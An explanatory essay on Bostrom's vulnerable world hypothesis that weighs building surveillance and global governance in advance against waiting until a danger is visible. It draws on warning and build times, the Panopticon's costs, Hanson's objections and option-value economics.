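# Whether surveillance and governance must be in place before a dangerous technology is discovered

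## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the question of timing

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks luck explains why nobody has drawn one yet, and a ball cannot be put back once it is out. If the urn does hold a black ball, the practical question is whether stronger policing and governance must exist before the discovery or can follow it.

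### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment, which he calls "easy nukes", based on the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived of the chain reaction. Fortunately, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In the thought experiment, anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by running a current from a battery through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

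Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he would have trouble from the start. Few of his colleagues would stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret, which is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Even if he and Einstein reached President Roosevelt, as they did in fact, and the government banned all nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the ban itself would be a clue. Physicists who had lost their field would guess at the reason, some would guess right, and some of those would tell their friends. Spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would work it out for themselves anyway.

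Simple arithmetic explains the pessimism. If each of *n* people who know a secret has an independent chance *p* of releasing it, the chance that nobody releases it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 500 people and a one per cent chance each, the secret has less than a one per cent chance of being kept.

Governments could also try to take away the ingredients, and might find the will to do so after losing a few cities. But no society can do without metal. Even if a state halted glass production and confiscated window panes, broken glass would still litter the landscape and people could hide batteries in their cellars. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, informants earn large rewards, police raid homes, and people caught with the materials are executed on the spot, yet many cities are still lost. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody left alive can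 assemble a bomb from the scrap. Even the optimistic version includes harsh surveillance, introduced only after cities have been destroyed.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from the possibility that some later discovery will be as destructive and as easy to use as a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery would be, if such a bomb were possible. In Bostrom's formulation, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

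That last phrase is his name for the present world order, and he defines it by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
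- Diverse motivations. There are many actors, with the usual human spread of motives. A large number pursue their own money, power or convenience, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" precisely, as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts longer than a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and in the Great Depression world output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Both thresholds are still well short of extinction. Bostrom set them at this level because he wanted a harm large enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic surveillance or world government. He thinks even people who deeply distrust state surveillance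 would accept much more of it if that were the only way to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Under the hypothesis, devastation follows if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic condition persists. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis without believing that civilization is doomed, since changing either of these would avert the outcome. In *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Catherine Brewer (2022) argues that it is not clear why anyone must take continued development for granted. This does not refute the hypothesis, which is only about what happens if development continues, but it is a fair point about policy and a reason to consider controlling research. Bostrom agrees that societies can sensibly forgo particular dangerous lines of work, but he considers stopping all invention unrealistic, and so harmful that success would itself be a catastrophe.

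Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but says that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He thinks the hypothesis gives one reason in favour of both surveillance and world government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves it to others to weigh this reason against other considerations, and gives no overall verdict on either measure. In a more recent interview, Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he judged that artificial intelligence and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from a stage at which they could destroy civilization.

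The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces the worry behind the hypothesis to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must destroy itself. His remedy was to abolish war, which would have addressed the danger from states but not from an individual who could build a weapon from simple materials such as a battery.

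### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom defines a vulnerability as a state of technology in which civilization is likely to be devastated under present institutions. He distinguishes four types.

**Type-1** is easy mass destruction, with "easy nukes" as the model case. The danger comes from what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the small fraction of actors who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and cannot be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of about eight billion. He offers no count to support this estimate, and it is the subject of Brewer's other main doubt. She argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe.

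How reassuring that is depends on how many attackers a technology needs. Bostrom contrasts two cases in which five semi-skilled people must work for a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the case may not count as a vulnerability. If they produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years. Nobody knows where the next dangerous technology will fall between such extremes, so Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. Suppose 8,000 people are willing to attack, and the number needed for devastation is spread in this way between one and 8,000. Cutting the willing to 4,000 averts only the cases that need more than 4,000 attackers, which make up log 2 / log 8,000 of the total, or about 8 per cent. Bostrom himself estimates that halving the number of willing people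 would cut Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. Brewer may well be right that such people are rare, but under these assumptions their rarity reduces the risk only slightly until their number gets close to zero.

**Type-2a** involves powerful actors, usually states, that have both the ability and an incentive to devastate civilization. The example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back, largely because the other side could not find its missile submarines. If a new technology made submarines easy to track, and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond, whoever struck first would come through nearly unharmed and the other side would perish. Each government would have to worry that the other was considering a first strike, and that fear alone could start the war, even if no one involved was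 unusually malicious.

In a **Type-2b** vulnerability, a great many people, none of them powerful, each do something slightly damaging because they gain from it, and the combined damage is devastating. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so the world heads for 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the three it might have expected. He also gives a more abstract version, in which an act saves each person a fraction *X* of annual income and civilization falls if half of humanity does it. He suspects that an *X* below one per cent would tempt that half. If people became altruistic enough to hold out until *X* reached two per cent, the change would help only where *X* lay between one and two per cent.

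A **Type-0** vulnerability is a hidden risk of accident in the discovery itself. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and consumes the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but such calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of six megatons, with an upper limit of eight. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium in it would not add to the yield. In 1945, the Manhattan Project had relied on a calculation, which proved correct, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. A case counts as Type-0 only if the disaster comes from bad luck, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated perfectly.

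Bostrom matches these types to two general remedies. Preventive policing, the capacity to detect and stop a prohibited act before anyone carries it out, addresses Type-1. Global governance, a reliable means of solving coordination problems between states, addresses Type-2a and most of Type-2b. Some dangers need both. A pathogen that one person could release to kill billions would require policing in every country, and therefore a way of dealing with any country that refused. Unlike the other types, Type-0 leaves no time to respond, because the disaster arrives with the discovery.

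### Warning time and build time

Someone could be sure that the hypothesis is true and still prefer to put off surveillance and stronger world governance until a particular danger is identified. There are good reasons to wait. Nobody has to pay for, or live under, a system aimed at something that may never arrive, and once the danger is known, its details will show what kind of protection is needed. Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a magazine version of the argument, call this the "wait-and-see approach" and doubt that it is feasible.

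A society can safely wait until a vulnerability is clearly visible before building protection only if *warning time* is at least as long as *build time*. Warning time is the interval between the vulnerability becoming clearly visible and the moment when protection must work. Build time is the time needed to win political support for a protective system, construct it and make it reliable. If build time is ten years and warning time is two, a society that waits is unprotected for eight years.

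In Bostrom's account, the build time for an international agreement includes explaining why states need one, answering objections, negotiating terms and setting up institutions, and holdouts can delay every stage. A surveillance system requires political work as well as engineering and testing.

Warning time can be negative, meaning that protection may have to be working before most people can see the danger. This can happen because the evidence leaves room for denial, or because explaining the danger in public would teach people how to cause it. Some harms may also be hard to notice early. In the Gulan Media interview, Bostrom gives the example, without claiming it is happening, of social media nudging public debate towards some violent or insane state, which people might not clearly notice until the process was far advanced.

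Nobody knows either length in advance, so the choice is a bet. Roughly, building early is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that a vulnerability opens during the period in question, and *q* is the chance that, if it does, the warning is too short to build the system. *e* is the chance that the system would then prevent the disaster, and *L* is the loss it would prevent. *C* is the expense and harm of having the system all that time, including lost privacy and the risk that a government turns it on its own citizens. The inequality is crude, because no one can estimate the numbers precisely and *C* could be enormous if the system ended in lasting tyranny. But it shows how people who agree about *p* and *L* can still disagree about what to do. One may expect long warnings, and another may think surveillance would miss the one attacker who mattered.

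### Collingridge's dilemma

Ordinary technology policy also faces a tension between acting early and acting late, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easiest to control in its early stages, when too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Control becomes harder because firms invest in the technology and users come to depend on it.

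Technology regulation since 1980 has gone better than the starkest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways, such as air pollution from combustion, so regulators can understand the risk even when the technology is new. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers can build in layers of redundant protection, and a limited number of competent organizations run the equipment. Elsewhere, regulation tends to lag and then catch up. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. But the article counts catching up as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

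A black ball violates that condition by definition. Acting late on cars led to years of bad air and an expensive clean-up, but acting late on easy nukes would mean the loss of the cities. The article's list of risks that regulators have handled badly includes newly identified mechanisms of harm and diffuse, weakly defined technological capabilities, and a Type-1 discovery could easily be both.

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless, and he recommended making choices that are easy to correct later and keeping a range of technical options open, so that no society depends on a single one. Genus and Stirling stress this less cited part of his work. The advice is hard to reconcile with knowledge that nobody can un-invent, and equally hard to reconcile with a worldwide surveillance system. Such a system is itself a technology, and its worst effects might also appear late, after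 powerful interests had gathered around it.

The timing question has five main answers. The first is to build monitoring and governance in advance, on the ground that some dangers will come with too little warning to build them afterwards. The second is to wait until a danger is visible and then use the evidence to decide what protection is worth having. The third is to control dangerous research at its source, so that the discovery comes later, reaches fewer people or never happens. The fourth is to reject standing surveillance altogether because of the harm that existing systems have already done. The fifth, which Bostrom raises, is to build the system but keep it off until it is needed.

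## The case for building monitoring and governance in advance

Bostrom turns to timing near the end of his 2019 paper, once he has argued that only much stronger policing and global governance could protect civilization against black balls in general. He does not number the steps of his argument, but it has five:

1. A general defence against black balls needs preventive policing and global governance, both far stronger than the world has now.
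2. Both would take years to build, and the politics could take decades.
3. Warning time may be only hours or days, and where denial or secrecy gets in the way it can be negative.
4. With so short a warning, it is too late to start building.
5. In some scenarios, therefore, the system must already exist when the discovery arrives.

Bostrom's own phrase "in some scenarios" limits his conclusion considerably. He claims that some black balls might come with too little warning, which is compatible with most coming with plenty. He also does not say whether, all things considered, the system should be built. He says he writes little about the difficulties and almost nothing about the possible harms because people already know them, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks the objections are weak.

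The conclusion is also limited to two powers, suppressing acts that a very large majority strongly opposes and resolving conflicts between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It does not directly support using cameras to catch shoplifters, for example. However, the argument does not require the means to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that the hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

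### Years to build, days to respond

The main evidence that governance is slow comes from the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could start at any time, and scrapping most of the weapons would have cut the risk and saved money, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Bostrom would not risk civilization on the possibility that a greater danger would force an agreement, since a more dangerous technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat or stay out. Agreements can also unravel during negotiations, because by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

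States' ability to watch their own citizens, at least in physical space, has grown faster and much more steadily than anything resembling world government. The trend online is less clear because of encryption and anonymity tools, though Bostrom points out that a state able to film every keyboard and screen would not need to break encryption. Even so, he thinks a sophisticated and fully reliable system would take many years to install.

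Bostrom illustrates the short warning with an imagined case in which a leading biology laboratory publishes a paper in *Science*, and about a week later a blogger seeking page views explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Intense controls might then have to start almost at once. The story is plausible, but Bostrom gives no historical example of a discovery that led to mass destruction within days of publication. His case shows that such a short warning is possible, but not how likely it is.

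Bostrom repeated the argument in the 2021 magazine essay he wrote with van der Merwe. They use the same imagined case, with the blogger now two days behind the scientists, and again doubt that states would cooperate in time. They do not mention that warning time could be negative. They also claim slightly less for a system built in advance. In 2019 Bostrom wrote that it would take civilization out of one dimension of the semi-anarchic default condition, but in 2021 they wrote only that it would bring civilization closer to stability. They again do not judge whether the case for surveillance and global governance outweighs the case against.

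Bostrom and van der Merwe define global governance as a world order with a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful dominant state, or a highly robust system of cooperation between states. They take no stand on which would be best. These arrangements would take very different amounts of time to build, and their essay gives no estimate for any of them.

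If Bostrom was right in the 2026 interview that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are not yet at the dangerous stage, there is still some time to build monitoring and governance.

### Why narrower measures fall short

Bostrom sees some value in measures less drastic than watching everybody, but he rejects each as a general solution to dangerous discoveries. Scientists could keep a discovery secret, governments could restrict the materials or deter attackers, and everyone involved could take more care.

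Secrecy fails because other scientists can rediscover what one group has hidden. The laws that enforce secrecy also have gaps. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American defence agencies can block a patent and order the inventor to keep quiet, but the law does not bind an inventor who never applies for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 goes further by classifying all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever produced it, until the government releases it. Even so, in the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

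Voluntary restraint has worked little better. Scientists' open debate about whether to publish certain avian flu results may have drawn more attention to them than ordinary publication would have. A journal that rejects a dangerous paper cannot stop its author from sending it to a less careful journal or posting it on a personal website. Bostrom admits that his examples may be skewed, because secrets that scientists kept successfully might not appear in the public record. This is a real gap in the evidence, but even if scientists keep a discovery secret, others could still make it independently.

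Restricting materials has helped with nuclear weapons, but it is no use if the ingredients are already everywhere, as in "easy nukes", or if too many industries depend on them. Biology falls somewhere in between. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. But an attacker can look for a country with laxer rules. Bostrom adds that the rules mostly restrict access to samples of microbes, while information and technique are increasingly the greater worry.

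Deterrence works only on people who want to avoid being caught. It would not stop the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. For a sufficiently destructive technology, even the certainty of arrest afterwards would therefore not be enough.

Greater caution has the narrowest reach, because it restrains only those who exercise it. A careful government in an arms race may have a careless rival, and a careful laboratory cannot restrain a malicious stranger. Risk assessment reduces danger only if someone acts on the results. Bostrom notes that it can also increase the danger, because a study of how a technology might cause a catastrophe is an information hazard.

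He nevertheless advises anyone who wants to stabilize civilization to consider starting with partial measures, particularly in biotechnology. For example, governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Bostrom and van der Merwe also propose more money and verification powers for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. They caution that such measures protect only against particular sets of dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

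How much this matters depends on where the danger lies. We would need a general defence if black balls could come from any field, but someone who thinks nearly all of the risk comes from biotechnology could accept the whole timing argument and still build monitoring and governance in advance only for biotechnology.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what a general defence might look like inside a country. The name refers to Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

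Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

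The system has some protections. It blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. In one variation, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see the full recording only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways a government could use such a system.

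He thinks that a state making full use of today's technology could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range. This is a judgement, and he does not support it with a trial or a model. He names the conditions on which success depends: how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behaviour, which includes the problem of false alarms.

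Extreme as the system looks, it may be best compared with what governments would do in a panic without it. Bostrom suggests that, after attacks had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Governments might detain anyone judged, on unreliable indicators, to have a more than one per cent chance of attempting such an attack. A partial Panopticon, with tags only for people on a list, could replace prison for these suspects. This is another reason to build early, since a state that cannot watch its suspects may imprison them instead.

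### What the Panopticon would cost

Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person for a year cost around US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than one per cent of world GDP. Whether that is right depends on whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity (PPP). PPP adjusts for price differences, so the output of poorer countries, where most things are cheaper, counts for more.

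The table combines world output from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) with mid-year population from StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which compiles population estimates by year.

| Year | Population | Annual cost at $140 each | Share of GDP at market rates | Share of GDP at PPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.81 billion | $1.09 trillion | 1.24% of $88.5 trillion | 0.78% of $140.6 trillion |
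| 2025 | 8.23 billion | $1.15 trillion | 0.98% of $118.2 trillion | 0.55% of $210.3 trillion |

In the year of publication, the claim was true at PPP but slightly false at market rates. Neither measure is obviously right, because states would buy cameras and chips at world prices, which supports using market rates, but pay monitoring staff local wages, which supports using PPP. By 2025 the claim was true on both measures, though only just at market rates and without adjusting the $140 for inflation. At $144, the total would have exceeded one per cent at market rates.

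The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent hardly affects the argument. More important, the $140 is a hypothetical price. Bostrom asks what would follow if the cost fell that far, and expects cheaper cameras, storage and computing to bring it down. At that price, 38 cents per person per day would have to cover the tag, the constant upload, the storage and analysis, and a share of the officers, inspectors and drones. If an officer cost as much as average world output per head, about $14,400 in 2025, one officer for every hundred citizens would use up the entire budget. Software would therefore have to clear nearly everything without human help.

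A flat cost per person would also be a heavier burden for poorer countries. In a country with an output of $1,400 per head, $140 is a tenth of the economy. Because a single unmonitored country could be enough for a Type-1 disaster, richer states would probably have to pay for poorer ones, and those payments would have to be negotiated too.

Bostrom suggests that at $140 the system might even save money, by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and so reducing spending on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figures for these savings and says they depend on the system working as advertised. The system would also have drawbacks that aren't financial.

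### Which vulnerabilities need protection in advance

The argument is strongest for a Type-1 vulnerability that emerges suddenly, with instructions that spread within days. If a single attack could kill billions, every country would have to be ready. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Preparation therefore has to start early enough for the slowest country to finish, including the time others need to persuade or compel it.

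Many Type-1 vulnerabilities might develop more slowly. A new technique could at first require special equipment and expert knowledge, and Bostrom allows that several years might pass before an average person could master it. During that period, laboratories could screen applicants more closely, and governments could prepare more lasting measures. If most dangerous discoveries follow this pattern, a partly prepared society may be able to finish preparing after the discovery.

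In a Type-2a case, such as a safe first strike, domestic surveillance does little because the danger comes from the state itself. It could even do harm, since Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on modern governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, and better means of control might add to that power. Better means of control could also make arms treaties easier to verify, but he considers the harmful effect at least as plausible.

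If a new technology makes a first strike safe, states need an agreement they can enforce, such as one to dismantle all nuclear weapons under intrusive inspection. The argument for acting in advance applies to this agreement, because frightened governments may not hold back through ten years of talks if a new sensor exposes every missile submarine. Bostrom therefore recommends using times of relative peace to strengthen the means of resolving international disputes, which someone could support while opposing the Panopticon.

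Type-2b harms usually accumulate slowly enough to police after the fact. In the "worse global warming" scenario, a state can punish polluters later, and it does not matter if a few escape. Getting every state to join in is harder, and again requires governance more than surveillance. Bostrom describes one exception, the "runaway mob", which kills anyone it meets who refuses to join, so it keeps growing and becomes harder to stop. He imagines that some invention, perhaps a clever cryptoeconomic mechanism, could make it far easier for criminal organizations to expand in a similar way. States might then need surveillance while such a group was still small.

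He mentions a second exception without connecting it to timing. Greenhouse gases might build up for a long period with little visible effect before temperatures suddenly shot up. The harm would accumulate slowly, but that would leave time to respond only if somebody could detect it and persuade others, and clear evidence would arrive only after most of the damaging emissions.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, the discovery itself causes the disaster, so only controls on research that are already in place could help. Better cooperation would not be enough, since a world government relying on the same mistaken calculation would approve the same experiment. More caution at the leading laboratory could help, but Bostrom points out that the benefit would be lost if less careful groups soon gained access to the technology.

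### From a possible short warning to a decision to build

If a vulnerability appears with only a few days' warning, and only a worldwide system could contain it, that system must already exist. But a measure can be necessary in some possible disaster without being worth taking. Surviving certain wars would require a deep bunker under every house, yet few people conclude that every house should have one.

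Bostrom argues that the more likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is, the stronger the case for surveillance and governance. But this overstates the case for building them early, because the hypothesis could be true even if every vulnerability came with twenty years' notice or in a form the system would miss.

Some invented numbers illustrate the earlier inequality. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a vulnerability opens in the next fifty years, a 30 per cent chance that the warning would then be too short, and a 50 per cent chance that the Panopticon would prevent the disaster. Building early then has a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing the disaster. If the disaster would kill 15 per cent of today's population, which is Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the expected gain is about 18.5 million lives. Fifty years of monitoring at $140 per person a year would cost about $58 trillion,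 or roughly $3 million per life saved. Halving all three guesses raises that to about $25 million, and people could easily disagree about each guess by more than a factor of two. The calculation also leaves out future generations, savings from lower crime, and any loss of liberty.

Building monitoring and governance in advance could increase or reduce political risks. Bostrom argues that a well-intentioned project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one built hastily in a crisis. That is possible, but it assumes that the earlier system would stay in good hands. He concedes in an endnote that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others to build versions without the same democratic safeguards.

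Building in advance also means seeking public support when, by Bostrom's account, it is hardest to find. He expects people to accept extreme surveillance after the loss of a few cities, but warns that without such undeniable evidence the will to act may never appear. Keeping the system on standby might make it easier to accept. Alternatively, societies might drift into near-total surveillance through a series of conveniences, such as consumer gadgets, targeted advertising and tools to prevent child abuse, until only a small step remained. The system would then exist before the discovery, but nobody would have designed it to stop a black ball or to resist abuse by a government.

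Even a finished system might need time to respond to something new. Software that detects preparations for known weapons will not necessarily detect the blogger's method. Someone would have to work out which objects and movements reveal it, then update the monitoring in every country within days or hours. The officers reviewing the alarms would also need to know what to look for, and each of them could then leak the method or use it.

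## The case for waiting until the danger is visible

Even a finished surveillance system would need adapting to whatever danger arrived, so it may be better to find out what the danger is before building one. Bostrom objects that the warning might be too short. That is a good objection to anyone who expects a long warning every time, but waiting can still be justified if there is a large enough chance that a system built early would be the wrong one or would never be needed.

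### What people learn by waiting

Which controls will work depends on what the danger turns out to be. A government that tried to control nuclear weapons in 1933, when Szilard had just conceived of the chain reaction, might have decided to watch every physicist, or every citizen. Because a bomb turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, governments can concentrate on the few plants able to produce them. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, guarding those plants would have achieved nothing. It took years of research to learn which materials a bomb needs, and anyone who had built a system of controls before then would have been guessing.

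The Panopticon has to watch everyone because its designers do not know whom or what to look for. A supporter could argue that it therefore does not depend on guessing correctly, since any attacker has to prepare somewhere and a camera could be there. But much of the system's expense and intrusiveness comes from its designers' ignorance, which waiting might remove.

A visible danger also makes people more likely to vote for controls and obey them, and governments that all believe in a threat have less reason to suspect each other's motives for proposing a treaty. Bostrom accepts that danger can create consent when early, limited disasters serve as "warning shots". A government that introduced the Panopticon today would have to impose it on citizens who had seen no evidence that they needed it, and might need much of the coercion that critics fear just to get people to wear the tags.

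Consent may still come too late, or lead to poor policy. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) warns that politicians may delay without justification when people would pay for precautions immediately and benefit only in the distant future. A society that plans to act once the evidence is in may therefore keep finding reasons to wait. Some dangers would also arrive without a smaller disaster first to serve as a warning. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the first attack would leave little time to act on the consensus it created. Policy made in haste can also be poor. An article in Lawfare on the American policy response to Claude Mythos, an AI model developed by Anthropic, accepts that some government review will probably be necessary, but doubts that an arbitrary process with unknown standards and contested legal authority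 would reliably improve safety.

The simplest reason to wait is that the danger may never arrive. Monitoring might cost a trillion dollars a year, and if the chance that a vulnerability appears is one in ten, there is a nine in ten chance that it would have none to guard against. The same money could pay for hospitals and vaccines, which are useful whether or not a vulnerability appears. Monitoring could still be worthwhile as insurance, but that depends on how its cost compares with the risk.

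### Hanson on extreme cases

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", a saying lawyers use to warn against changing the law with extreme cases in mind. Hanson thinks policy about the future may go wrong in the same way if it concentrates on very unlikely, very bad scenarios.

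This could happen with surveillance because a rule designed for one extreme case also applies to all the ordinary ones. The Panopticon would exist to stop a few attackers, who might never come, but billions of other people would wear the tag every day. If officials judged the system by its original purpose, no amount of everyday harm would seem large enough to count against it.

Hanson adds that too much governance could end in disaster, just as too little could allow a black ball to destroy civilization. He thinks it may be very hard to weigh one unlikely extreme against the other. He objects that Bostrom sets aside the well-known drawbacks of stronger governance. Hanson argues that anyone who looks for new advantages of governance under future technology should look for new drawbacks too, since the familiar list may be incomplete. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive.

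Societies still have good reason to spend something on preventing unlikely disasters. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the loss of 15 per cent of the world's population, and a one per cent chance of that amounts to an expected loss of about 12 million lives. Studying ordinary cases also can't teach anyone how to deal with a first black ball. Hanson's point is better as a warning that a vivid scenario such as "easy nukes" can make one kind of extreme outcome feel much more likely than another that has been described less vividly.

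Hanson also worries that existing institutions do especially badly with extreme scenarios. He mentions the policy world's poor response to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology, but does not describe what went wrong, so the example is hard to assess. If he is right, this also counts against waiting, because a government that has just lost two cities is dealing with an extreme scenario too, and has less time to think. In the meantime, he suggests making it the priority to improve the capacity to govern, so that societies can get more of the benefits of governance with fewer of its harms. That is also early preparation, although it does not require surveillance.

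### Option value

Waiting keeps a choice open until people know more, and economists call this benefit *option value*. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in the same year. Some economists call it "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older concept that depends on risk aversion.

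*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) sets out a simple version with two periods. In each period, someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, so developing in the first period settles the second as well. Nobody knows how much preservation and development will be worth in the second period until it begins.

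Suppose that developing a piece of land will yield 60 in the second period, and that preserving it will yield either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. A planner who waits can preserve the land if preservation turns out to be worth 100 and develop it otherwise, which yields 80 on average. A planner who compares only the average values of preservation and development, 50 and 60, will see no reason to delay development. The option value of waiting is the difference between 80 and 60, so developing at once is worthwhile only if it brings more than 20 in extra profit during the first period.

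In general, if *X* is the second-period benefit of development, *Y* is that of preservation, and E means the average over what might turn out to be true,

option value = E[max(*X*, *Y*)] − max(E[*X*], E[*Y*])

This can never be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the values can do at least as well on average as someone who must choose beforehand. It also does not depend on the chooser disliking risk. Fisher shows that the formula is equivalent to one economists use for business investment, where a firm can gain by postponing a factory until it knows the price of its product.

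He stresses that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker will learn something by waiting, and will learn it while the decision is still open. A ten-year wait is wasted if it yields no information, or if the information arrives only on the day of the attack.

The argument for waiting compares giving up present freedoms for universal surveillance to developing a piece of land, because either may be impossible to undo. A state that waits can still build the surveillance later. If it has a good chance of learning in the meantime whether a civilization-destroying technology exists and what it looks like, it should give up the option to wait only for a large benefit.

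### When both mistakes are irreversible

In the land example, a planner who waits loses at most one period's profit. Someone who waits to build protection against a black ball may lose civilization, and with it any later choice. Building the system too early may also leave no later choice, if it leads to permanent tyranny. Bostrom warns that if a sufficiently harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Because either mistake could be final, we can't decide between building and waiting by the rule of avoiding the irreversible action.

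Economists have noticed the same problem in less dramatic cases. An OECD account of cost–benefit analysis points out that the costs of a policy, like its benefits, can be irreversible. A fishing fleet, for example, is a large investment in boats that their owners cannot easily use for anything else. A surveillance system would also involve specialized equipment, but people might find it much harder to remove an agency that has collected private information about everyone than to write off the cost of the cameras.

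Reversibility is partly a matter of degree. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, suggests asking how far an action's effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, and how far people could undo them if they tried. A camera network would soon stop working without electricity or staff, but the habits and powers that had grown up around it might last longer. The essay also points out that delay can mean missing an important opportunity. This could apply to an international agreement that is possible only while the great powers are on good terms.

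Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time passes. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the special seriousness of losing something unique. A trillion dollars spent on unnecessary monitoring is gone, but societies can produce more wealth. The death of more than a billion people, or a lasting end to political freedom, would be the more serious kind of loss.

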